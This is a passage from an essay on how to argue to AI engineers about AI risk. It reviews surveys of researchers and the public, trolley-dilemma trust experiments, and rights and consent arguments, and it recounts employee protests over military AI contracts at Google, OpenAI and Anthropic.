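But counting only people now alive also gives more weight to what AI could do for them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes this argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by curing aging. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x*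 below about 97 percent.

At a risk just below 97 percent, launching would raise average life expectancy, but it would mean near-certain immediate death and a small chance of an extremely long life, a gamble few people would choose. The threshold also depends on the medical benefits. If superintelligence added only 20 years, launching would raise life expectancy only at risks below 33 percent. Bostrom also adds safety progress, discounting and quality of life to the model, but leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

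His argument also gives a way to estimate the harm from delay. About 170,000 people die every day. On the extreme assumption that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, postponing it by six months would result in about 31 million more deaths. To make up for them, the delay would have to cut the chance that superintelligence kills all 8 billion people by about 0.4 percentage points. Delaying one company's model would probably postpone superintelligence by much less than six months, though it might also reduce the risk by less.

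In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. But for many settings, the best policy in the paper's models is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is close to what the colleague in the release example wants. Still, anyone who leaves future people out of the argument to make it more acceptable should expect an engineer to reply that patients would die during the delay.

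### Eight introductions to AI safety

*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, a pilot survey that Gates ran with Collin Burns in 2022, is the nearest thing to a test of such arguments on engineers. The roughly 28 researchers, picked at random from conference authors, all rated the same eight pieces. Five were by AI researchers: Steinhardt, Sam Bowman, John Schulman, Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano. Gates, who is not an AI researcher, contributed a talk about the 2022 interviews. The other two were by Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, both of Open Philanthropy.

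| Overall rank | Piece | Minutes allowed | Place in reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steinhardt, blog series | 30 | 2nd |
| 2–3 | Gates, talk on researchers' views | 45 | 6th |
| 2–3 | Bowman, essay for language researchers | 30, shared with Russell | 1st |
| 4–5 | Schulman, common arguments about alignment | 15 | 7th |
| 4–5 | Russell, essay | 30, shared with Bowman | 1st |
| 6 | Christiano, talk on alignment research | 30 | 5th |
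| 7 | Cotra, essay on why alignment could be hard | 30 | 4th |
| 8 | Carlsmith, talk on existential risk | 30 | 3rd |

The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field. In written comments, they asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers, and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Steinhardt's introduction to his series *More is different for AI* contrasts an "Engineering" approach to AI safety, which starts from existing systems, with a "Philosophy" approach, which uses thought experiments about very advanced ones. Consistent with these responses, he put the median machine-learning researcher's sympathy for the second approach at about zero percent.

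The ranking has several other possible explanations. Readers knew who had written each piece, and Carlsmith's lack of a technical background was an obvious target. An audience member at his talk asked what qualified a philosopher to discuss the subject. Carlsmith replied that the worry can be assessed abstractly, without the details of how people currently train AI, and these researchers probably disliked that sort of answer. But status can't be the whole explanation, because Russell and Christiano are well-known AI researchers and Gates's talk outranked both of their pieces.

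Length doesn't explain much either, since Gates's talk was the longest item. The order is a bigger problem, because it was the same for everyone, and the three lowest-ranked pieces came third, fourth and fifth in a three-and-a-half-hour program. They may have ranked low because they were the least appealing or because they followed Steinhardt. Randomizing the order for each reader would have helped to separate these explanations.

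Participants knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, which may also have influenced their answers. Gates thought this made little difference, as they seemed happy to criticize. The top two average ratings for liking were also close, at 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates on a seven-point scale. A reader who ran a rough significance test found that chance could easily produce such a difference.

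The least-liked pieces, by Cotra and Carlsmith, were also among the most direct about existential risk. One commenter therefore worried that gentler introductions might draw people into work that has little to do with existential risk. A researcher could finish Steinhardt's posts believing that AI systems will behave in surprising ways as they grow, but still see no reason to delay anything. However, Gates spent most of an hour on alignment and existential risk, and the talk still did well, so directness alone does not seem to put researchers off. It may have helped that Gates was reporting what other researchers had said.

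We can learn little from this about the moral part of the argument, because Carlsmith spent nearly all of the talk on factual premises. He skipped the question of whether losing control to AI would be a catastrophe because people rarely disagree about it. Researchers who disliked the talk may have had no objection to adding up expected harms.

### A hundred conversations with academics

Marius Hobbhahn describes similar reactions from live conversations in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). He was a PhD student in Tübingen, Germany, and had talked to between 100 and 200 academics, mostly other PhD students. The count includes brief chats, poster sessions and talks.

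Most people were more open to the subject than he had expected, but they disliked alarmism. When he began with existential risk, they were less likely to take him seriously, and he thought they suspected a Pascal's mugging or a bid for attention. He found this understandable, since he is skeptical of claims that nuclear power plants will drive humanity extinct because he can't think of how it would happen. Someone who has never heard how AI could cause extinction is in the same position. He had more success starting with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding what a neural network is doing.

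This suggests that extinction is a poor opening, but it doesn't show that expected harm is a poor argument. In Hobbhahn's conversations, people usually responded well to detailed explanations, like those by Cotra and others, of how AI could go wrong, although Cotra's essay ranked seventh of eight in the pilot survey. The difference may be that people can ask about a doubtful step in a conversation but not when reading an essay.

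Hobbhahn also did better when he explained why some people worry about AI than when he tried to convince people to share that worry. He wrote that being the target of persuasion can feel like a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, independently compared academics' past suspicion of AI safety to suspicion of religious recruiters. Transformer reports that safety research has since become more accepted among academics.

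Even those who agreed the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on. They needed to publish and saw safety research as a risk to their careers. Hobbhahn had the most success when he suggested a safety topic close to the person's existing research, though some people just wanted to relabel what they were already doing.

His account is limited because he kept no systematic record, chose his pitch to suit the occasion and judged the reactions himself. He says professors were the most dismissive, but he had met only a handful of them. He also admits that the conversations may have become easier over the years because his pitch improved or his standards fell.

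### Tests on the public

Larger tests of messages about AI risk have used the general public, and they measured quite different things.

For the main poll in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, AI Impacts asked 500 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power, showed each of them one argument, and asked again. Twenty percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it, and the rest gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, so the arguments had very little effect, much like the readings Field gave to AI experts.

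One of the eleven arguments was a control, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music. As expected of a control, it was among the worst at raising people's estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. This is another reason not to treat the pilot survey's ratings as evidence of persuasion.

In an earlier round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. Most engineers already know a few counterarguments, so they may react more like this group than like the people in the main poll. The argument from expert opinion did worst. It cited expert estimates of the chance of extinction, such as 5 percent, when the participants' own average was 24 percent. A commenter suggested that the lower number pulled participants' estimates down.

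*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on six themes. In it, 1,063 Americans saw the messages in sets of four and chose which would make them most and least likely to do something, such as sign a petition. Jobs came first overall and children also did well, while existential risk came last.

This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to start a mass movement over extinction, but it doesn't show that the extinction messages failed. The method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message could still persuade people. The test also didn't record whether anyone signed anything. With three messages per theme, a single bad one can pull down the average, as happened with mental health. And the test compared different harms rather than different moral reasons, since job loss and extinction are both bad outcomes.

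People can also agree with a warning that would not move them to act. In a 2023 poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. They could do so without choosing between that worry and others, a choice that Trippenbach and colleagues required of their participants.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for direct warnings. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then took questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to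 56.9 percent.

These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they were already far more worried than the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. There was no comparison group. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results, and some who answered may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

Prior knowledge made a large difference. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten who described their knowledge as expert raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that the event lowered experts' estimates, but engineers who have heard the arguments about extinction many times probably have more in common with the experts than with the newcomers.

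## Why people distrust those who would trade harms for benefits

Under the expected-harm calculation, letting some people die can be the right choice if more will live as a result. An engineer who hears a colleague reason this way may think less of the colleague. Psychologists have studied this reaction by telling people how a stranger answered a moral dilemma and then measuring how much they trust the stranger. These experiments measure trust in a person rather than agreement with an argument, but they are relevant to persuasion because few engineers can check every factual claim in a warning about AI, so they have to rely partly on whoever is making it.

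### The footbridge and the trust game

Psychologists call these puzzles sacrificial dilemmas. In one of the best known, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Adam is standing on a footbridge over the track, next to a very large stranger. He can save the workers only by pushing the stranger off the bridge. The stranger's body will stop the trolley, but he will die. Anyone who says Adam should push is endorsing instrumental harm, because harming the stranger is the means of saving the workers.

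Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, showed 195 Americans, recruited online, two answers to this dilemma. One person said Adam should push, because it is better to save five lives than one. The other said he should not, because killing is wrong even if it has good consequences. The participants rated the person who opposed pushing as more moral and more trustworthy, by more than one standard deviation on each scale.

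Ratings cost nothing, so the researchers also used a trust game, which has three steps:

1. The first player receives a small sum, such as 30 cents.
2. The first player sends any part of it to the second player, and the researchers multiply whatever the first player sends.
3. The second player returns as much or as little as they like.

Suppose the first player sends all 30 cents and the researchers double it to 60. The first player gains if the second player returns more than 30 cents but loses the full 30 if the second player keeps everything, so sending money is a bet that the other person will be fair.

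In one experiment, 144 people played for real money, each with a single partner. They sent 59 percent of their money to partners who had refused to push the man and 40 percent to partners who would have pushed him, a difference of about six cents. Seventy-four percent said they would rather play with someone who refused.

### A preference for predictable partners

The researchers explained these results with a theory about how people choose whom to cooperate with. When people have a choice, those who seem reliable get more offers. Someone who would never kill an innocent person, whatever the benefit, is a more reliable partner because you might one day be the person whose death would help everyone else. Such a person also appears to have a normal emotional aversion to hurting people. If our ancestors preferred such partners, an instinct against sacrificing people could have spread even though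 it sometimes leads to more deaths.

In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation with Crockett, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, speaking from a consequentialist's position, explained why you couldn't trust him: "under some circumstances, I might decide to break the rule".

Three other dilemmas help test the theory. In the trapdoor version, Adam drops the stranger onto the track by flipping a switch, without touching him. In the switch version, Adam diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker instead of five. The worker's death is a side effect, since the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. In the third dilemma, a wounded soldier caught in a trap begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death, and the commander can prevent the torture only by killing him.

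| Dilemma | Participants who accepted the killing | Money sent to a partner who refused it | Money sent to a partner who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 27% | 63% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 39% | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 73% | 53% | 59% |
| Wounded soldier | 75% | 51% | 64% |

The money was imaginary in the first three rows, and chance could explain the gap in the switch row. Still, people distrusted the partner who accepted the killing even when Adam didn't touch the victim. The distrust disappeared when the death was a side effect and reversed when the killing spared the victim something worse. The researchers concluded that people want partners who respect others' wishes and don't use them as tools.

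The researchers rejected a simpler explanation suggested by the second column, that people sent more money to whoever had given the popular answer. Participants who would have pushed the man showed no clear preference for a partner who agreed with them, and 35 percent of those who saw nothing wrong with pushing still wanted a partner who refused.

### Putting strangers before family

The footbridge dilemma doesn't test impartial beneficence, which matters more for warnings about AI. Everett and colleagues studied it in 2018 in four online studies with 2,086 participants. In the first, some people read about Janet, an engineer who could spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families who had lost theirs in a flood. Others read about Susan, a grandmother who could spend a $2,000 prize on mosquito nets for poor families or on repairs to her grandson's car.

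Participants rated a woman who helped the strangers as far less loyal than one who helped her family (*d* = 1.61, meaning the average ratings were 1.61 standard deviations apart). They also rated her as somewhat less trustworthy (*d* = 0.37) and expected her to make a worse friend and spouse. But they thought she was just as moral and would make an equally good boss and a better political leader (*d* = 0.42).

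The second study, with 953 people, compared the two kinds of dilemma directly. Positive numbers in the table mean participants favored the person who refused to sacrifice anyone or who put family first.

| What participants judged | Sacrificing one to save many | Helping strangers over family |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 1.04 | 0.05 |
| Loyalty | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Suitability as a friend | 1.00 | 0.50 |
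| Suitability as a boss | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Suitability as a political leader | 0.22 | −0.26 |

The instrumental-harm column is worse for the consequentialist in every row except loyalty. This fits the partner theory, because a friend who would harm you for the greater good is more alarming than one who might only neglect you for it. A political leader, by contrast, is supposed to be fair to strangers.

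The results for bosses and leaders are less consistent than those for friends. In the third study, participants slightly preferred a boss who put family first. The advantage for impartial leaders did not appear in the third or fourth study, while the loyalty gap appeared in all four.

Behavior also differed less than opinion did. In the second study, one dilemma was about killing someone to identify a vaccine. Players sent 20 cents out of 30 to a partner who had refused to do it and 17 cents to one who had agreed. There was no gap for the footbridge dilemma, which the researchers suspect regular participants in online studies had seen too many times. When the choice was between family and strangers, players sent about 18.5 cents whichever choice their partner had made.

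Everett and colleagues warned that effective altruists could face this kind of suspicion. Their warning is about how others see the movement. People who are willing to sacrifice someone in a dilemma are not necessarily impartial. *Effects of perspective switching and utilitarian thinking on moral judgments* reports that healthcare students who accepted such sacrifices scored higher on a questionnaire about instrumental harm (a correlation of 0.41) but no higher on one about impartial beneficence (0.01). Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, goes further, arguing that ordinary people who accept the sacrifice are not expressing a utilitarian outlook. So an engineer who worries about future generations is not especially likely to approve of pushing someone off a bridge to save others. Their colleagues may not know that, particularly if the engineer talks about maximizing the number of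 lives saved.

### Whether the distrust is deserved

The partner theory works best if people who refuse the sacrifice are better partners. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) tested this in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* by measuring how much people returned as the second player. Each had 60 cents and could return any part of it to a first player who had sent 20. The 38 people who refused the trapdoor sacrifice returned an average of 33.2 percent, and the 34 who accepted it returned 34.4 percent, so both groups gave back about the 20 cents the first player had sent.

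The researchers then asked a larger group to guess how much each type of person would give away if they were free to keep everything. People expected those who refused the sacrifice to give 30 percent and those who accepted it to give 24 percent. The real figures were 22 and 24 percent.

The first comparison had fewer than 40 people on each side, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in trustworthiness. Both games were also played between strangers, and someone with a strong sense of duty might be especially reliable toward friends and coworkers. Capraro and colleagues mention another study in which people who refused sacrifices did contribute more to a group, though only with imaginary money. On balance, people seem to infer more from a trolley answer than they can learn from it. A colleague who makes an outcome-based argument may therefore lose some trust even if they are perfectly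 trustworthy.

### Warm people and competent people

Engineers might care less about a colleague's warmth than about the colleague's competence. Jin and Peng (2021), in *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, asked 210 Chinese college students to rate a fellow student who had consistently accepted or consistently refused sacrifices. On a seven-point scale, they rated the student who refused as warmer (4.91 versus 3.79) but less competent (4.07 versus 4.65) than the one who accepted. Earlier Western experiments had found the same pattern.

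This suggests that outcome-based reasoning could help a speaker among people who prize competence, but the 2018 studies make that advantage doubtful. In two of the three studies with sacrificial dilemmas, the American participants rated the person who refused to make the sacrifice as slightly more competent, and in the third there was no difference. Outcome-based reasoning does fairly consistently make a speaker seem less warm.

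Jin and Peng also found that people adjust their moral answers to suit the impression they want to make. Students accepted more sacrifices after preparing for an interview for a job that called for competence, and fewer after preparing for one that called for warmth. Engineers who talk about costs and benefits at work may also be trying to seem competent, so what they say in a meeting could be a poor guide to which arguments persuade them.

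### Trusting the people who agree

*Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) is the strongest challenge to the 2016 findings. Bostyn and Roets had confirmed the original result in an earlier replication. The new study used 32 versions of one dilemma, in which a doctor in a military hospital can save several patients from a gas leak by venting the gas into a room with a single soldier in it. The versions varied in five ways, including whether the gas was lethal and how many patients it threatened. Each participant played trust games with eight partners, four who would vent the gas and four who would not.

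Participants' trust in a partner depended heavily on their own opinion about the dilemma and little on its details. Participants who would have vented the gas gave partners who agreed with them about 2.7 more credits out of 10 than partners who disagreed. Among participants who would not have vented it, the difference was about 1.5 credits, again in favor of partners who agreed. Most participants favored venting, so on average they placed more trust in partners who accepted the sacrifice. Bostyn and colleagues add that the same favoritism is present in the sacrificial dilemmas of the 2018 studies, whose authors had not emphasized it.

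This fits the earlier table fairly well, since the partner who gave the majority's answer received more money in all four dilemmas. However, participants stated their own view only after seeing their partner's answer and deciding how much to give, so some may have changed their opinion to match that decision. The study also dropped 470 of its 1,400 participants, mostly because they failed a question about the rules that the researchers later thought was confusing. Including them did not change the main result.

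By a rough calculation from these figures, a speaker who accepts the sacrifice earns more trust on average than one who refuses when more than about 36 percent of listeners would accept it themselves (2.7 × *s* > 1.5 × (1 − *s*), where *s* is that share of listeners). The threshold can't be exact, because 39 percent accepted the trapdoor killing and players still sent more money to partners who refused. People probably distrust those who accept sacrifices somewhat more than disagreement alone would explain. But an audience in which half the listeners accept such trades should still react quite differently from one in which a quarter do.

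### How engineers might answer

So engineers' own views matter a good deal, but there is very little direct evidence about them. The trust experiments used students and online workers who played games for a few cents with strangers they would never meet. An engineer who has worked with someone for three years has much better evidence of that person's character than one answer to a trolley problem.

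Indirect evidence suggests that engineers accept sacrifices more often than the public does. Caviola and Greene report in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that people who do well on problems with a tempting wrong answer are more likely to give utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas. In the standard problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Engineers presumably do well on such problems. People also give more utilitarian answers when they read a dilemma in a second language, as many AI researchers would if it were in English.

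AI engineering is mostly male, which may also matter. In *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, 35 percent of the boys accepted the footbridge sacrifice, compared with 22 percent of the girls. Boys and girls did not differ significantly in the switch case. Even the boys' figure is only about at the 36 percent threshold, so being male would not be enough to make an audience of engineers favor someone who would push.

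A profession can also attract people with particular moral views. *Do Moral Judgments in Moral Dilemmas Make One More Inclined to Choose a Medical Degree?* reports that 70 percent of first-year medical students refused to push the man, while 57 percent of high-school students would have pushed him. Perhaps medicine appeals to people who already believe in doing no harm. But only 28 percent of the adolescents in the other study would have pushed him, so the gap between the two samples of teenagers is larger than the gap between the medical students and either the public or the high-school students. Because samples vary this much, it would be risky to infer anything about engineers from a single class of them.

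The larger surveys of technical people don't measure whether they would sacrifice one person for five. *Exploring the relationship between moral intuitions and ethics education*, for example, covers 1,668 first-year engineering students in the United States, the Netherlands and China, who filled in a questionnaire about broad moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a survey of about 125 people who work on AI alignment. In a comment on the results, Berg wrote that these researchers broadly supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. How much they valued liberty predicted their answer better than any other personality or moral measure in the survey. This hints that concern about outcomes doesn't fully explain even safety researchers' views. The result is hard to interpret, however,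 because a person who values liberty might object to companies imposing a risk on everyone or to governments stopping research.

### Which trades a warning about AI involves

No warning about AI matches the footbridge exactly, but some come closer than others.

The colleague who wants a six-month delay might be accepting that some patients will die waiting for treatments the model could have helped to find. That resembles the switch case more than the footbridge case, because the deaths would be a side effect of the delay and would be caused by disease rather than by the colleague. Caviola and Greene also describe omission bias, the tendency to judge people more harshly for causing a harm than for failing to prevent it. Releasing a model is an action and waiting is not, so this bias should favor the colleague, though it may not help much with an engineer whose mother is one of the patients.

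Some AI companies argue that they should build dangerous systems before less careful rivals do. This is closer to instrumental harm, because the company deliberately creates one danger to avoid a worse one. The comparison is still loose, since Adam's plan requires the stranger's body, while the company's works best if nobody gets hurt. However, the company also has a commercial motive, which Adam lacks. Participants in the 2018 studies already saw people who accepted a sacrifice as much more strategic than those who refused it (*d* = 2.04), and a commercial motive would probably strengthen that impression. The company's own engineers may be an exception. Many took the job knowing this argument, and if Bostyn and colleagues are right, they should be more willing than outsiders to trust an executive who makes it.

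An appeal to protect future generations is a case of impartial beneficence. The experiments suggest that coworkers might doubt the speaker's loyalty, since the speaker puts people who don't yet exist ahead of the team and its customers, but would not think less of the speaker's morals. Future people may be an even harder cause than flood victims because, as Caviola and Greene note, people feel less empathy for future generations than for people alive today. A professor or politician might make the same argument with less harm to their reputation, though the results for leaders were mixed.

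Distrust could do the most damage to the credibility of the speaker's factual claims. An engineer who thinks a colleague would break a rule for the greater good may also wonder whether the colleague would exaggerate the chance of disaster for the same reason. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

Admitting that the choice is painful may help a little. In one of the 2016 experiments, some partners who would have pushed the man said the decision was very difficult, and others said it was very easy. Participants rated the first group as more moral (*d* = 0.55), but there was no clear sign that participants trusted that group with more money. So a colleague who says that a delay could hurt patients might seem more decent, but others might be no more likely to believe their estimates.

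## Arguments from rights and consent

The trust experiments suggest that people prefer partners who would refuse to use them for someone else's benefit. A rights-based argument turns that refusal into a general rule against using people this way.

### Limits that benefits cannot outweigh

Suppose a company has to choose among several AI projects. Someone who reasons only from outcomes picks the one with the best expected result. Someone who believes in rights first rules out every project that would violate a right, however large its benefits, and then compares the rest. Philosophers call this kind of limit a side constraint, and engineers will recognize the method as constrained optimization. Many defenders of rights allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe, though. That makes the limit less firm for AI, because some companies say they are building it to prevent a worse outcome.

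Surveillance is a fairly clear example. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, objected to letting the American government use the company's AI for mass domestic surveillance. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei called this a threat to fundamental liberties. The objection grows stronger as AI improves, because better AI makes surveillance easier.

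His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, was mostly about reliability rather than rights. He wrote that current AI is too unreliable for them, offered to help improve it, and accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense. This objection weakens as AI improves. A rights-based objection would be that no machine should decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

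Discrimination can also violate rights while producing a net benefit. A hiring model might choose better employees on average but reject qualified women more often than equally qualified men. A woman who lost a job this way still has a valid complaint, even if the employer gained overall. Some AI ethics researchers prioritized present harms like this one in their response to a 2023 call for a pause in AI development.

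Some evidence suggests that the public judges AI by more than its risks and benefits. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI. The researchers could predict very accurately how acceptable people found each one from how risky, beneficial, dishonest and unnatural it seemed, and from whether it seemed to reduce accountability. But their model adds these qualities together, so it can't show whether anyone would hold to a limit regardless of the benefits of crossing it.

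### The consent argument

The most ambitious rights-based argument about AI concerns everyone alive:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a grave risk without their consent.
2. A company that releases an AI system it may be unable to control exposes everyone to such a risk.
3. Most of those people have not consented.

If all three are true, the company wrongs these people even if no disaster follows.

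The earlier objection about drivers and airlines applies to the first premise. If everyone at risk had to consent, one person could ground every plane by refusing, so the argument needs a narrower premise.

One option is to require consent only for risks above a threshold. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of death for each person. A release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone would exceed it a thousandfold, while one with a 1 in 10 million chance would need no consent, although the expected loss among 8 billion people is 800 lives. Small risks also add up, since a thousand releases that each fall just below the limit would together carry a risk of almost 1 in 1,000. The limit would therefore have to cover the whole industry, and somebody would have to divide it among the companies. People would also still have to argue about probabilities, because nobody can tell whether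 a release is over the limit without estimating its risk.

Another reply is that people may impose risks on each other when everyone gets a fair share of the benefits. Most people endangered by cars also ride in them or buy goods delivered by truck, and insurance can compensate many victims. But an AI company's owners and staff would receive an unusually large share of the profits from a risky release, while people who never use the product would share the danger, and nobody could claim compensation after human extinction.

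Defenders of rapid development can answer that AI might benefit everyone enormously. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy even if it is very likely to kill everyone. But this shows at most that people might have a reason to accept the gamble. It doesn't remove the need for their consent, just as a surgeon needs a patient's permission even for a beneficial operation.

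Public authorization is probably the best answer to the driving objection. Drivers don't ask each pedestrian for consent, but legislatures make traffic laws and regulators certify aircraft, and in a democracy voters can replace the people in charge. On this view, an AI company would need approval from a legitimate public body rather than consent from each of 8 billion people. An engineer can support this without wanting AI development to stop.

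The view that public authority can make a risk legitimate leaves two difficulties. One country's government could authorize a risk to foreigners who have no vote there. On this view, a company that refuses a lawful request from an elected government also needs to explain why. Amodei argued that mass surveillance is legal only where the law has not caught up with AI. That may be right, but it means legal permission is not always enough to make a risk legitimate.

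### What researchers said they would refuse

In the studies above, nobody asked engineers whether the consent argument persuades them. The best-known survey on related questions is in Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues' *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In September and October 2019, they contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 responded. Each respondent was asked whether they would support or oppose other researchers in their country working on two of three military applications.

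| Application | Strongly opposed | Average answer, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 |
| Military logistics | 6% | 0.5 |

Thirty-one percent of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. Most were predicting how they would act in a situation they had never faced.

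The researchers did not object to all military work, but their answers don't show why they opposed some of it. Someone might oppose autonomous weapons because they think machines should never decide to kill, or because they expect the weapons to make wars more frequent. Distrust of the armed forces could also explain some of the opposition. Respondents who worked in the United States gave its military an average trust rating of 0.73 out of 3, compared with 1.56 from the American public.

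The surveillance answers are a little surprising because the same researchers rated mass surveillance among the five most important problems for companies and governments to manage. They may see a difference between watching everyone and helping an intelligence agency watch particular targets.

Sixty-eight percent of respondents in the 2019 survey wanted AI safety to receive higher priority, up from just under half in a similar 2016 survey. The two surveys defined AI safety differently, so opinion may have changed less than these figures suggest. The 2019 definition also included making systems more robust and trustworthy, which people can support without worrying about extinction.

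Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to be academics, and that the sample may underrepresent industry researchers who work on products. The answers are also seven years old and predate the companies' current military contracts. The more recent evidence comes from what employees of AI companies have signed and done.

### Project Maven

In 2018, Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked for a fixed limit, a policy against ever building warfare technology. They also argued from outcomes, warning that the project would damage Google's brand and make recruiting harder.

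Zhang and colleagues report more than 3,000 signers, and IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports roughly 4,000. Several employees resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

The moral reason may have mattered less than the signers' bargaining power. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former employee who resigned over Maven and thinks that layoffs and cost-cutting have since weakened tech workers. The former employee also says Google learned from the episode and shut down many of the internal mailing lists that employees had used to organize.

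Whether the campaign succeeded depends on an engineer's moral reason for supporting it. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, so an engineer who wanted less AI in drone warfare may have achieved little. An engineer who thought it was wrong for Google to take part got what they wanted, at least for a while, though Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles in February 2025.

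### Anthropic's refusal and its rivals' employees

The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's models widely when the two got into a dispute over a new contract in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for all lawful purposes, and its spokesman, quoted by Common Dreams, said it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Anthropic insisted on excluding domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 26, Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms.

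Employees at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signers on February 27. The letter had nearly 900 by March 10, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly a thousand.

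OpenAI had signed its own Pentagon deal within hours of the breakdown in Anthropic's talks. Its head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned, saying the limits on surveillance and autonomous killing deserved more deliberation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Employees may have contributed to his apology and decision to renegotiate, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT at the time.

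In April, about 600 Google employees, mostly people who work on its AI systems, asked Pichai to reject all classified military work. They wrote that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses (SiliconANGLE, *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter*, 2026). That is closer to an argument from professional duty than to one from anybody's rights. They also had a practical reason for asking Google to refuse all classified work, which was that harmful uses might otherwise occur without their knowledge (Quartz, 2026). A limit on two uses does little good if the people who want it can't check whether anyone is breaking it.

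Google signed the contract anyway. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that the letter had reached around a thousand signatures. The contract describes Google's AI as not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

At least two DeepMind employees resigned over military work. Alex Turner, a research scientist, describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) how months of internal efforts to prevent a military contract failed. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who quit because they feared AI might turn against humanity. But people who resign on principle may have more than one kind of reason. Liguori said she could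 not work for a company that was going to help kill people, and she also told colleagues that the race to deploy AI agents would be "a net evil".

The dispute has continued inside DeepMind. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarizes a WIRED report that two unions applied on November 12 for help getting a ballot on union recognition, which would cover about 1,000 British staff. Objections to military contracts are one reason for the campaign.

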